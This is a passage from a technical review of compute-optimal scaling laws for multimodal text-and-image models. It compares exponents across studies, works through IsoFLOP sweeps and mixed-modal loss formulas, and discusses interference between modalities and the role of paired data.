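Wu and colleagues measured that cost directly, but for models that output only text. Their models read image patches without any loss on them, so they never learn to generate a picture. They trained the largest model on 250 billion text tokens with 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token, and published its average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks at regular intervals. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a checkpoint partway through a run is a reasonable stand-in for a shorter run. The same models can therefore be compared against both baselines:

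| Multimodal tokens per text token, r | Accuracy after 250 billion text tokens, % | Accuracy after 250 billion tokens in total, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| 0.2 | 45.2 | 44.1 |
| 0.3 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

The multimodal models score 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than the text-only model at equal text tokens and 0.3 to 0.7 points lower at equal compute, so whether images appear to help or hurt depends on the baseline. Neither gap is far above the noise. On one of the 16 benchmarks, a test of spatial reasoning, the text-only model's accuracy fell from 40.3 to 36.0 per cent between its last two checkpoints, which shifts the average by 0.3 points.

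Wu and colleagues find one consistent benefit, on puzzles about mazes and maps posed entirely in text. The multimodal models outperform the text-only ones on these puzzles, and the gap grows with model size.

Their budget-compensation rule is the source of the compute requirements listed earlier for these mixtures. They fit the text loss of each mixture as

L_text = E + (K_r / C_text)^β

where C_text is the compute spent on text tokens, E and β are the same for all mixtures, and K_r is a compute scale fitted separately for each r. A mixture has the same loss as a text-only model with budget C₀ when the two fractions are equal:

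K_r / C_text = K₀ / C₀, so C_text = (K_r / K₀) · C₀

The ratio K_r / K₀ is the share of the text-only budget that the mixture must spend on text. Adding the multimodal tokens multiplies the cost by 1 + r:

C_total = (1 + r) · (K_r / K₀) · C₀

For r = 0.3, the fitted ratio is 0.899. If the text-only model uses 100 units of compute, the mixture needs 89.9 units for text and 0.3 × 89.9 = 27.0 units for multimodal tokens to reach the same loss. The total is 116.9 units, or 16.9 per cent more compute.

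The 27.0 units of multimodal compute replace 10.1 units of text compute, so at this ratio a multimodal token reduces the text loss about as much as 0.37 text tokens. At r = 0.1, 9.5 units replace 4.8, so the figure is about 0.5. The multimodal data consists of captioned images and interleaved documents, so some of its tokens are words, and these may account for much of the reduction in text compute.

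The fits only go up to r = 0.3, but many unified models train on equal parts of text and images (r = 1). Even if the 10 per cent saving on text held at that ratio, matching a text-only model would take 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times its compute. The rule also does not account for the added difficulty of learning to generate images with the same parameters.

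## Sweeps that find the best model size for each compute budget

Most of the experiments above fix the model's size and vary its data. A developer with a compute budget must also choose the size, and the best size may differ between text and images. An IsoFLOP sweep can estimate both sizes from one set of unified models, because each model has a text loss and an image loss.

### How an IsoFLOP sweep works

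The procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues used for text has four steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets C. For each budget, choose several model sizes N and set the number of tokens to D = C/(6N), so that every model at that budget uses the same compute.
2. Train all the models and measure their losses on held-out data.
3. For each budget, fit a parabola to the losses, L = p(log N)² + q·log N + r. Its lowest point, log N = −q/(2p), gives the best size N_opt, and D_opt = C/(6N_opt) follows.
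4. Fit a straight line to log N_opt against log C. Its slope is a, and b = 1 − a.

The Chinchilla formula can stand in for real training runs in a worked example. At a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs it gives these losses:

| Parameters N | Tokens D | Size penalty | Training penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 billion | 0.448 | 0.281 | 2.419 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.354 | 0.342 | 2.386 |
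| 2 billion | 50 billion | 0.280 | 0.415 | 2.385 |
| 4 billion | 25 billion | 0.221 | 0.504 | 2.415 |

A parabola fitted to these four losses has its minimum at 1.46 billion parameters, close to the exact optimum of 1.45 billion. At a hundred times the compute budget, the best size is eight times larger, so the exponent a = log 8 / log 100 = 0.45.

The curve of loss against model size is shallow near its minimum. A model twice the best size has a perplexity only about 1.6 per cent higher. A developer therefore loses little performance by choosing a slightly wrong size, but researchers need accurate loss measurements to locate the minimum.

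### The sweep of unified models

Tong and colleagues ran this procedure on Transfusion-style models. They measured next-token loss on DCLM web text and flow-matching loss on CC12M images, and estimated the best model size separately for each loss. They repeated the sweep with mixture-of-experts models that had 16 times as many experts as each token used, counting only active parameters in N.

| Models | Loss | a (model size) | b (tokens) | b/a |
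|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Language | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| Dense | Vision | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| Mixture of experts | Language | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| Mixture of experts | Vision | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.78 |

In the dense models, language follows the Chinchilla pattern, in which model size and training tokens grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best model for text is about 3.0 times as large and trains on 3.4 times as many tokens. The best model for images is only 2.3 times as large and trains on 4.3 times as many tokens. Tong and colleagues describe vision as more "data-hungry" than language.

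In the mixture-of-experts models, the gap between the two values of *a* shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, almost entirely because the value for language falls. This is likely because these models already have many more parameters in total than they use for any one token, so additional compute helps more when it is used to train on more tokens.

Two other observations by Tong and colleagues fit the view that language needs parameters more than vision does. In a trained model, more experts specialised in text than in images, even though a term in the training loss encouraged balanced use of the experts. At 10²¹ FLOPs, switching from dense models to experts lowered the unified model's text perplexity from 13.3 to 12.3 but barely changed its FID, which went from 39.3 to 39.2.

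### How far the 14-fold and 51-fold figures reach

From the dense exponents, Tong and colleagues calculate that vision's need for data, relative to language's, grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. The calculation removes compute from the two power laws. Since N_opt ∝ C^a, compute grows as N^(1/a), and therefore

D_opt ∝ C^b ∝ N^(b/a)

D_vision / D_language ∝ N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57

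Making a model 100 times larger multiplies the ratio of image tokens to text tokens it needs by 100^0.57 ≈ 14, and making it 1,000 times larger multiplies the ratio by 1,000^0.57 ≈ 51. A 1-trillion-parameter model would need about 51 image tokens for every text token only if a 1-billion-parameter model needed equal amounts of both. The mixture-of-experts exponents give much smaller factors, about 5 and 10.

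The result is very sensitive to the exponents. Because they are rounded to two decimals, the factor at 1 trillion parameters could be anywhere from about 35 to 80. If the true a for vision were 0.40 instead of 0.37, the factor would be 13, and at 0.34 it would be about 275. Tong and colleagues publish the exponents without uncertainty intervals.

The extrapolation is also long. The comparisons between models end at 10²¹ FLOPs, where the Chinchilla formula gives a best text model size of just under 2 billion parameters. Growing a model from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters multiplies compute by about 2.4 million along the language trend and about 130 million along the vision trend. The 14-fold figure is already well beyond the tested sizes, and the 51-fold figure is best read as an illustration of what would follow if the gap stayed constant.

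The effect of these exponents looks smaller at equal compute. The ratio between the best model sizes for text and for images grows with compute C as C^0.10, so a 2.4-million-fold increase in compute widens it by a factor of about four. A model sized halfway between the two would be about half the best size for one and twice the best size for the other. Judging by the worked example, an error of this size would raise perplexity on text by one or two per cent.

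Tong and colleagues conclude that a developer of a large dense model must either undertrain vision or overtrain language. That holds if the ratio of text to images stays fixed. A developer could instead raise the share of images as the model grows, but this would take more total compute.

### Which tokens the compute budget includes

Tong and colleagues set C ≈ 6ND but do not specify whether D counts all the tokens used to train a unified model or only those of the modality being tested. The choice does not affect their exponents as long as the ratio of image to text tokens is constant across the sweep, because text compute is then a fixed share of total compute. Changing the definition shifts every point by the same distance along the logarithmic compute axis and leaves the slope a unchanged.

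The definition matters a great deal for the comparison with single-purpose models. Tong and colleagues trained text-only models and models that only generate images from captions, and compared them with unified models at 10²¹ FLOPs:

| Measure | Dense, unified | Dense, single-purpose | Experts, unified | Experts, single-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM perplexity (lower is better) | 13.3 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
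| Notes perplexity (lower is better) | 23.7 | 23.8 | – | – |
| FID (lower is better) | 39.3 | 41.5 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| DPG (higher is better) | 0.622 | 0.598 | – | – |

If the budget covers all tokens and half are text, as in most of these researchers' experiments, the dense unified model trained on half as much text as the text-only model. By the Chinchilla formula, that alone should raise perplexity by about 7 per cent, from 13.6 to 14.6, but the measured value is 13.3. To explain the difference, images would have to lower text perplexity by almost a tenth, far more than in the addition experiments, where they changed it by a few per cent at most.

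The results are easier to explain if each kind of data has its own budget. The unified model would then have trained on as much text as the text-only model and as many images as the image-only model, using about as much compute as the two combined. The benefit would be having one network that does both jobs about as well as two separate models, but it would not save training compute.

The gaps are small under either reading. With the Chinchilla constants, a 2 per cent difference in perplexity at this budget corresponds to roughly a quarter more compute. Compared with the text-only model, the dense unified model is ahead by about that much and the unified model with experts is behind by slightly more. Tong and colleagues fit a separate curve with a loss floor to each model family and find similarly small gaps across the whole compute range, which is stronger evidence than any single pair of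 scores.

### Studies that find other exponents

The closest comparison is *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, whose mixture-of-experts models also learn to produce images, predicting discrete image tokens with the same next-token loss as text. The researchers fitted a formula to 268 runs instead of running an IsoFLOP sweep, and calculated a = β/(α + β) as 0.50 for both text and vision. They used the Chinchilla formula with extra terms for interference between kinds of data, and their models had 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters.

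That result is less firm than it looks. The main table gives α = 0.50 for vision, but the full list of fitted coefficients gives 0.568, which would make a about 0.47. The researchers also refitted the formula to only the smallest models, to test how well it predicts the largest. The coefficients from those fits imply very different allocations:

| Model sizes in the fit | a for text | a for vision |
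|---|---|---|
| Two smallest | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Three smallest | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Four smallest | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Five smallest | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| All six | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The fits with four or more sizes agree better on vision, and a balanced split is the most reasonable reading. The formula predicts losses well throughout, with an error of at most 2.5 per cent on the largest models when the fit includes five sizes. It can do so even when the exponents are poorly determined, for the same reason that the parabola in the worked example is shallow.

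The remaining studies cover models that take images as input but generate only text. Their "multimodal" loss measures how well a model predicts the words that accompany an image, so it reflects image understanding, not image generation.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on text, captioned images and interleaved documents. Most were dense models that took in image patches directly. The value of a was 0.52 for both text and captioned images, and 0.53 for interleaved documents. The training mixture had a larger effect, with a at about 0.52 when captioned images made up 40 or 45 per cent of the data and 0.57 to 0.58 when they made up 20 or 30 per cent. Captioned images contain more image tokens than text tokens, so a larger share of image tokens favoured longer training over larger models.

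Wu and colleagues found a slight shift in the same direction. In their mixture-of-experts models, the value of a for the multimodal loss fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the ratio of multimodal to text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3. For language, it stayed close to 0.65 at every ratio, including in models trained on text alone.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, used mixture-of-experts models of nearly the same sizes as Wu and colleagues but obtained 0.42 to 0.43 for language. They obtained 0.46 for the multimodal loss with a pretrained image encoder and 0.57 without one.

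| Study | What the model does with images | Model type | a, language | a, images or image-text data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Reads and generates, flow matching | Dense | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Tong and colleagues | Reads and generates, flow matching | Experts | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* | Reads and generates, discrete tokens | Experts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
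| Shukor and colleagues | Reads only | Dense | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Chen and colleagues | Reads only, pretrained encoder | Experts | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Chen and colleagues | Reads only, no encoder | Experts | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Wu and colleagues | Reads only, no encoder | Experts | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.69 |

Estimates for language alone range from 0.41 to 0.65, a spread more than twice the gap between language and vision that Tong and colleagues report. We can therefore learn little about images by comparing values from different studies. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and only Tong and colleagues find a clearly lower value for images.

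### How the fitting procedure moves the exponents

Research on text models shows that procedure alone can change the estimated exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.50 and blamed the gap mainly on the learning-rate schedule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the Kaplan result on two web-text collections and then correcting one suspected cause after another. They found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential. The gap came from leaving out the compute used by the last layer, using a warm-up of the wrong length for smaller models, and keeping optimiser settings fixed across model sizes. With all three corrected, their estimate agreed closely with that of Hoffmann and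 colleagues.

The last layer takes up a larger share of a small model's compute than of a large model's, so leaving it out underestimates the compute of small models by a larger fraction. The best model size at low budgets then appears smaller than it is, and the line relating best size to compute budget becomes too steep.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the gap between the two studies' exponents to Kaplan and colleagues leaving vocabulary tables out of their parameter counts and working with small models. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under those conditions, they obtained exponents close to Kaplan's.

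Bethune and colleagues' 320-million-parameter model, whose vocabulary tables hold three quarters of the parameters, illustrates the effect. Making the network five times wider multiplies the parameters in the tables by 5 and those in the blocks by 25, which brings the total to 3.2 billion, ten times the original. If the larger model is the best size at a hundred times the compute, a is 0.50 when N includes all parameters and 0.70 when N includes only the blocks.

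The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, also steepens the line. At a fixed budget the largest models train on the fewest tokens, so a warm-up of fixed length takes up the largest share of their training and makes them look worse than they should at low budgets.

Both conditions hold in the study by Wu and colleagues. They leave the vocabulary tables out of N and C, their smallest model has only 71 million active parameters, and their warm-up lasts 2,000 steps, or about 17 billion tokens. They also use training loss instead of held-out loss, and they measure it partway through longer runs. Their value of 0.65 for language may therefore be too high. Chen and colleagues, who report 0.42, count the operations per token more directly and use validation loss. These choices may explain much of the difference, although the two studies also use different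 data.

The same runs can give different exponents depending on the fitting method. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models trained with real images and with padding in place of the images. For the text loss, the parabola method gave a = 0.649 with images and 0.645 with padding. The other common method, which takes the lowest loss across all the training curves at each budget, gave 0.578 in both cases. Changing the method moved the exponent by about 0.07, while replacing the images with padding moved it by at most 0.004.

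Fitting parabolas can also bias the estimate of the best model size. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted them to artificial losses without noise. The method recovered the correct law exactly when size and data had equal exponents in the loss formula. With the unequal Chinchilla exponents, the true curve is lopsided, so the parabola's minimum falls slightly to one side of the true one. The error was about 4 per cent for models between one sixteenth and sixteen times the best size, and 0.3 per cent for models between half and twice the best size.

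An error that is the same at every budget leaves a unchanged. But if the tested sizes are centred on the best size at one budget and far from it at another, the error varies with compute and changes the slope of the line. Czech and colleagues simulated such a drift and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the budget of Meta's Llama 3 405B. The resulting misallocation wasted 0.2 per cent of the compute with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents, and 10.1 per cent with the unequal exponents that Shukor and colleagues fitted to their mixture-of-experts models.

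Tong and colleagues use the parabola method and find strongly unequal exponents for vision. The bias from lopsided curves would not change this gap, but drifting grids could widen or narrow it. Fitting the whole loss formula directly to the same runs would be a useful check.

### Encoder, loss type and architecture

Chen and colleagues replaced a pretrained SigLIP 2 image encoder with a simple projection of raw patches, keeping the data, transformer sizes and training settings the same. The multimodal a rose from 0.464 to 0.570, and repeatedly refitting resampled data gave non-overlapping 80 per cent intervals of 0.458 to 0.472 and 0.546 to 0.595. The language a barely changed, from 0.422 to 0.427. Without the encoder, the transformer has to learn to process raw images as well as text, which takes more parameters.

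Pretraining seems to matter more than the encoder's presence. Shukor and colleagues also trained models with a separate image encoder, but trained the encoder from scratch. Their published ratio of parameters to tokens implies an a of about 0.54 for these models, compared with 0.53 for those without an encoder.

Tong and colleagues use a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, so their exponent for vision may be low partly because the encoder has already done some of the work. When they added experts at constant compute, the image loss kept improving with SigLIP 2 but levelled off with the FLUX.1 autoencoder. A sweep with raw pixels or an ordinary autoencoder could therefore give a different exponent.

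The type of loss is also a plausible cause, but the evidence is more about the best model size at a given budget than about how that size grows with compute. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports a sweep on text alone, at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. The best continuous diffusion model had 3.4 times fewer parameters than the best autoregressive model and 1.8 times fewer than the best discrete diffusion models, so it trained on correspondingly more tokens at equal compute. Its loss fell at a similar rate to theirs as compute grew. Since all the models learned text, the difference comes from the training method rather than the data.

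This fits the pattern that flow-matching vision is data-hungry while vision with discrete tokens scales like text. But flow matching does not always produce a low a. The image-only models of Liang and colleagues also used it, with an ordinary autoencoder, and had an a of 0.57.

Mixture-of-experts models had a lower exponent than dense models in both studies that compared them. The exponent for language fell from 0.47 to 0.41 in the study by Tong and colleagues, and the average over all data fell from 0.53 to 0.36 in the study by Shukor and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* also uses mixture-of-experts models but reports an exponent of 0.50 for text. It counts all parameters, including inactive experts and vocabulary tables, and the tables make up 45 per cent of its smallest model and 13 per cent of its largest. Its assumption that compute is proportional to total parameters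 is therefore only approximate.

No study has yet changed only the image loss while keeping the encoder, architecture and fitting method constant, so for now the asymmetry is a finding about flow-matching models with a strong pretrained encoder. The evidence is stronger for dense models, where the gap of 0.10 is larger than the 0.07 difference that changing the estimator produced in *More Than Seeing*. The gap for mixture-of-experts models is 0.05, which is smaller than that difference.

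## Formulas that predict loss from the mix of text and images

An IsoFLOP sweep finds the best model size for only one mixture of text and images, so a developer who changes the mixture has to repeat the sweep. Some researchers have therefore developed scaling laws that predict the loss from the number of parameters and the number of tokens of each kind of data. These laws include terms for how one kind of data affects the learning of another. The terms are hard to estimate because the effects are often no larger than the laws' prediction errors.

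### Competition and synergy in the first mixed-modal law

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues published the first law of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). They ran more than 250 experiments with transformers of 8 million to 30 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. The data covered seven modalities: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, computer code, and molecules written as strings. They converted all of it to discrete tokens, with 1,024 per image, so that a single next-token loss applied to every modality.

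They began by fitting the Chinchilla formula to each modality alone. Both exponents were 0.13 for images, against 0.18 (model size) and 0.22 (data) for text. They then trained models on seven pairs of modalities, with half the tokens from each, and fitted

L(N, D_i, D_j) = ½·[L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] − C_ij + A_ij/N^α_ij + B_ij/(D_i + D_j)^β_ij

Half the bracket is the average loss of two separate models, one for each modality. The synergy constant C_ij is the most that joint training could lower this average if the two kinds of data share information. The last two terms measure competition, the extra loss from sharing a limited network and a limited training run, and they shrink as the model and the data grow.

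Joint training gives a lower loss than separate training when C_ij exceeds the two competition terms. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two sides are equal the competition barrier. Their baseline is two models of N parameters each, trained on different halves of the data. Together, the two models use as much compute as the mixed model but have twice as many parameters.

For speech and text, the point on the barrier that needed the least compute was 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Training at that point takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs and uses only 1.6 tokens per parameter. This is the least compute that cancels the competition, which is different from the best use of that compute. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a text model trained with the same compute would have about 8 billion parameters and train on 160 billion tokens.

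To test the prediction, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, on text and on both. They used 50 billion tokens, slightly more than the predicted amount. The largest mixed model crossed the barrier, as predicted. The models used for the fit had at most 6.7 billion parameters, so the test is a real extrapolation, but it covers one pair of modalities and no images.

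The formula predicts only the average loss on text and images, so a designer of unified models cannot tell from it which modality's loss rises when the two compete. Aghajanyan and colleagues also fitted it only to equal mixtures.

### Effective parameters and effective tokens

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (October 2026) fills both gaps with a separate loss for each modality and a term for each direction of influence. Its 268 runs trained mixture-of-experts models to predict text, image and audio tokens, on up to 150 billion tokens per run. Each layer had 16 experts, of which a token used two, plus one that every token shared. For a modality m, the loss is

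L_m = E_m + A_m/(N_eff)^α_m + B_m/(D_eff)^β_m

This is the Chinchilla formula with two substitutions. The effective parameters N_eff are the part of the network that remains useful for modality m when the network is also trained on other data. The effective token count D_eff is the number of fresh tokens of modality m that would train the model as well as the actual mixture does.

The effective parameters are

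N_eff = N · exp(c_m · (1 − h_m))

where h_m is the modality's share of all training tokens and c_m is a fitted coefficient. The fit gave −0.46 for text, −0.85 for vision and −1.87 for audio. At a 10 per cent share, text keeps exp(−0.46 × 0.9) = 0.66 of the parameters, vision 0.47 and audio 0.19. The size penalty A_m/(N_eff)^α_m is then about 15 per cent higher for text and about 50 per cent higher for vision than in a single-purpose model of the same size.

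The effective tokens are

D_eff = D_unique · φ(r) · exp(Σ v_k→m · h_k)

D_unique counts each token once, φ(r) is the value of showing the data r times, and v_k→m is the transfer from modality k to modality m. A negative v means interference. The exponential keeps the token count positive, whereas a simpler formula that subtracts a fixed number of text tokens for every image token could make it negative when the mixture is mostly images.

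Vision and text interfere with each other about equally, with v = −0.558 from vision to text and −0.583 from text to vision. The paper illustrates the first value with 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens. Vision is then one eleventh of the data, and it reduces the effective number of text tokens by approximately 0.558 × (1/11) × 1 trillion = 50.7 billion, or 49.5 billion using the full exponential. By the Chinchilla formula, losing this 5 per cent of the text raises perplexity by less than 0.3 per cent.

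| Share of text / vision tokens, % | Text: effective parameters | Text: effective tokens | Vision: effective parameters | Vision: effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 10 / 90 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The table gives each quantity as a fraction of its actual value. The modality that makes up less of the mixture loses the most, and in typical pretraining mixtures that is vision.

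The vision loss averages over two kinds of data, half with the image first and half with the caption first. When the researchers refitted the vision terms separately for each order, the transfer from text was +0.400 for image understanding, measured by the loss on captions that follow an image. It was −0.716 for image generation, measured by the loss on image tokens that follow a caption. In an equal mixture, the text makes each understanding token worth 1.22 tokens and each generation token worth 0.70. Positive transfer doesn't guarantee a lower loss for understanding, since text still takes up part of the network.

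The remaining factor covers repetition:

φ(r) = 1 + R·(1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R))

The fitted R is 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio. For vision, a second pass over the same images counts as 63 per cent of a pass over new ones, a third as 23 per cent and a fifth as 3 per cent. Under the formula, repeated images never count for more than two passes over new ones. In the training runs, models with more than about half a billion parameters did worse with 5 billion image tokens shown five times than with 15 billion unique ones, while the two smallest models did almost equally well on both. A single R for all sizes cannot reproduce that difference. R was also fitted to discrete codes, and diffusion models might tolerate more passes because they add fresh noise each time.

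The researchers used the law to plan a model with 120 billion parameters, 29 billion of them active, and a budget of 15 trillion tokens. The available data was 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion vision tokens and 500 billion audio tokens, and all three losses counted equally. The best plan used only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens and went through the vision data 2.6 times and the audio data 5.3 times. Under the law, then, more than two passes over a modality's data are best when that data is scarce and its loss matters as much as that of text. The plan uses a hundred times more tokens than any run used to fit the law.

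### How firmly the coefficients are known

The researchers tested the law on three runs left out of the fit. One trained a new, larger model. The other two continued training a text-only model that had already been trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Held-out run | Error in text loss | Error in vision loss | Error in audio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion parameters, from scratch: 185 billion text, 7.5 billion vision and 7.5 billion audio tokens | +2.5% | −0.1% | −2.1% |
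| 8.3 billion parameters, continued: 10 billion text, 20 billion vision, 20 billion audio | −6.7% | +0.1% | −0.1% |
| 8.3 billion parameters, continued: 40 billion text, 5 billion vision, 5 billion audio | −1.0% | +1.7% | −0.1% |

Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6 per cent of the measured loss. The exception was the prediction of text loss in a run with little text, where that loss jumped when the new data arrived and did not settle before training ended.

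These percentages make the law look more accurate than it is, because most of each loss is an irreducible floor. The fitted floor for vision is 5.67 nats, so the 1.7 per cent error on a vision loss of 6.49 is about 13 per cent of the part that training can reduce. The 2.5 per cent error on text is 0.06 nats, which makes the predicted perplexity 6 per cent too high. The new model's data was also 92.5 per cent text, and the law predicts hardly any interference with text in that mixture. The test therefore supports the law's forecasts of total loss much more than its estimates of interference.

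Removing terms from the formula shows which ones improve the fit. The average error on the fitted runs rises by 49 per cent without the repetition factor and by 38 per cent without capacity sharing. It falls by 0.7 per cent without the six transfer coefficients, though the largest single error grows from 2.2 to 2.6 per cent. The average error therefore gives almost no support for the transfer coefficient behind the example of 50.7 billion cancelled tokens.

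Refitting the law to fewer model sizes shows the same weakness. For each refit, the table also gives the text tokens cancelled in the 1-trillion example and the rise in text perplexity in an equal mixture. The perplexity calculation uses the Chinchilla constants in place of the base formula, with 0.76 billion parameters and 250 billion text tokens.

| Model sizes in the fit | v, vision to text | c, text | Text tokens cancelled | Rise in text perplexity |
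|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two smallest | −0.037 | −0.662 | 3 billion | 4.9% |
| Three smallest | −0.568 | −0.538 | 52 billion | 6.1% |
| Four smallest | −0.584 | −0.418 | 53 billion | 5.2% |
| Five smallest | −0.277 | −0.706 | 25 billion | 6.2% |
| All six | −0.558 | −0.457 | 51 billion | 5.4% |

The transfer coefficient varies fifteenfold, yet the total penalty to text stays between 5 and 6 per cent. In a mixture of two modalities, capacity sharing and transfer both depend on the share of the other modality, so the fit can attribute more of the penalty to one and less to the other with little change in the predicted loss. The overall penalty from mixing is therefore better established than its division into lost capacity and lost data. The estimates of transfer from audio to text and to vision are even less certain. Their spread across refits exceeds their average, and the researchers treat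 audio as neutral for both.

The fitted values also depend on how the data is tokenized. This law's vision exponents are 0.5 or slightly more, about four times the 0.13 that Aghajanyan and colleagues found for images. Its image vocabulary has 131,000 entries, compared with 8,192 in their work, and the models, data and loss floors also differ. The paper that introduced this law describes it as a framework to refit for each setting, and says other tokenizers or training losses will probably shift the coefficients.

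### Whether interference fades as models grow

The two laws disagree about very large models. In the 2023 law, the competition terms vanish with scale and the synergy constant remains, so joint training ends up better than separate training. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* has no such constant and argues that with unlimited data and capacity for the target modality, other data should not change the lowest achievable loss. Under this law, interference fades to zero in that limit and joint training gives no benefit.

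*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (November 2026) adds a third possibility, a penalty on text that does not shrink with model size. Its models read images through a pretrained encoder and write only text. For text mixed with captioned images, the formula is

L_text = L₀ + A/(D_base)^α + C/N^η + B₀ · ρ(R) · Φ

R is the multimodal share of the training tokens, and Φ rises from 0 to 1 as training on the mixture proceeds. The function ρ(R) = kR/(kR + 1 − R) describes competition between the two kinds of data. The fit gave k = 0.105 and B₀ = 0.741 for text, so the full penalty, B₀ρ(R), is 0.025 nats when a quarter of the tokens are multimodal, 0.07 at a half and 0.24 at 82 per cent. Above 82 per cent, the model's text ability collapses and the formula no longer holds.

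D_base is a weighted count of tokens, with fitted weights. For the text loss, a caption-data token counts as 0.44 of a text token, which offsets a small part of the penalty. For the caption loss, a text token counts as only 0.013 of a caption-data token, so training on text alone does almost nothing for captioning.

The researchers let the penalty vary with model size N as N^−γ. For text, γ was 0.02, effectively zero. For the caption loss, where a denser mixture is an advantage, the effect shrank as N^−0.5. The models had 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, a range that may be too narrow to reveal a slow decline in the text penalty. But the result challenges the assumption in both other laws that larger models overcome interference. It also suggests that captions alone can harm text performance, since these models never learn to produce images.

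A more sweeping claim comes from Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, who argue that adding images leaves scaling laws "fundamentally fragmented". Their proposition of "fractured multimodal scaling" writes the loss as

L = λ·L_text + (1 − λ)·L_vision + Δ(N, D_text, D_vision)

and concludes that the exponent of the combined loss in N must lie between the exponents of text and of vision. A multimodal model could then never scale faster than the better of its two parts.

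Mohsin and colleagues assume this bound without proof and give no form for the interaction term Δ. If Δ is zero, the bound follows from their power laws, because the combined exponent is an average of the text and vision exponents, weighted by each part's share of the loss. With a nonzero Δ, it can fail. Suppose the text and vision losses both fall as N^−0.1, their weighted sum is 2.0, and joint training subtracts a constant 0.2. The bound allows only an exponent of 0.1, but the actual exponent is 0.1 × 2.0/1.8 ≈ 0.11. Mohsin and colleagues cite Aghajanyan and colleagues in support, but the synergy term in that work is such a constant.

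When the average loss is a sum of two power laws, one for text and one for images, the one that falls more slowly makes up a growing share of the total as the model grows. The average therefore increasingly reflects the modality that scales worse, even if text and images do not interfere with each other.

### Paired and unpaired data

None of these formulas accounts for how much of the data is paired, meaning that text and images appear in the same example. Ma and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* that earlier studies never varied the pairing while holding the amount of each modality fixed. Adding captioned images to a pool of text changes both the total amount of data and the proportion that is paired, so a study that does this can't separate their effects.

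They isolated pairing in three small classification tasks. In the clearest task, the model received an image and an audio clip, each containing four digits, and had to output a four-digit label. The label's first digit appeared only in the image, the second only in the audio, and the third in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of one image digit and one audio digit, so neither input alone gave any information about it. The other two tasks used questions about photographs. One used a small network on frozen image and text features, and the other used a pretrained multimodal transformer with 210 million parameters.

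More pairing lowered the loss in all three tasks when the amount of each modality was fixed. Unpaired examples helped with the first three digits but never with the fourth, which the model could learn only from pairs. The loss on the fourth digit stayed at chance until the model had about 2,900 distinct pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times in total. In the transformer task, the model needed a median of about 2,550 pairs to do better than chance.

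Ma and Narayanan split the data-dependent loss into four parts, for information available from either modality, only from the first, only from the second, and only from the two together. Only paired data reduces the last part. They fitted their formulas to runs in which less than half the data was paired, then predicted the loss when all of it was paired. The best of their 16 variants had an error of 3.2 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for the best extension of an earlier law, which added a pairing term to the 2023 formula.

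The split into four parts does not explain most of that improvement. Variants with neither a threshold for pairs nor a discount for unpaired data had errors of 9.6 to 11.1 per cent, no better than the extended 2023 law. The error fell to between 3 and 5 per cent only when both features were present. The most accurate variant also had 12 fitted parameters, compared with 8 in the older law.

The 2023 test of synergy combined untranscribed speech with separate text, so its gain cannot have come from learning how particular recordings match particular sentences. Aghajanyan and colleagues use "synergy" for any advantage of joint over separate training, whereas Ma and Narayanan use it for information that exists only in the combination. The vision data in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, however, consists of captioned images, so the paper's transfer coefficient from vision to text combines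 the effects of images, captions and pairing.

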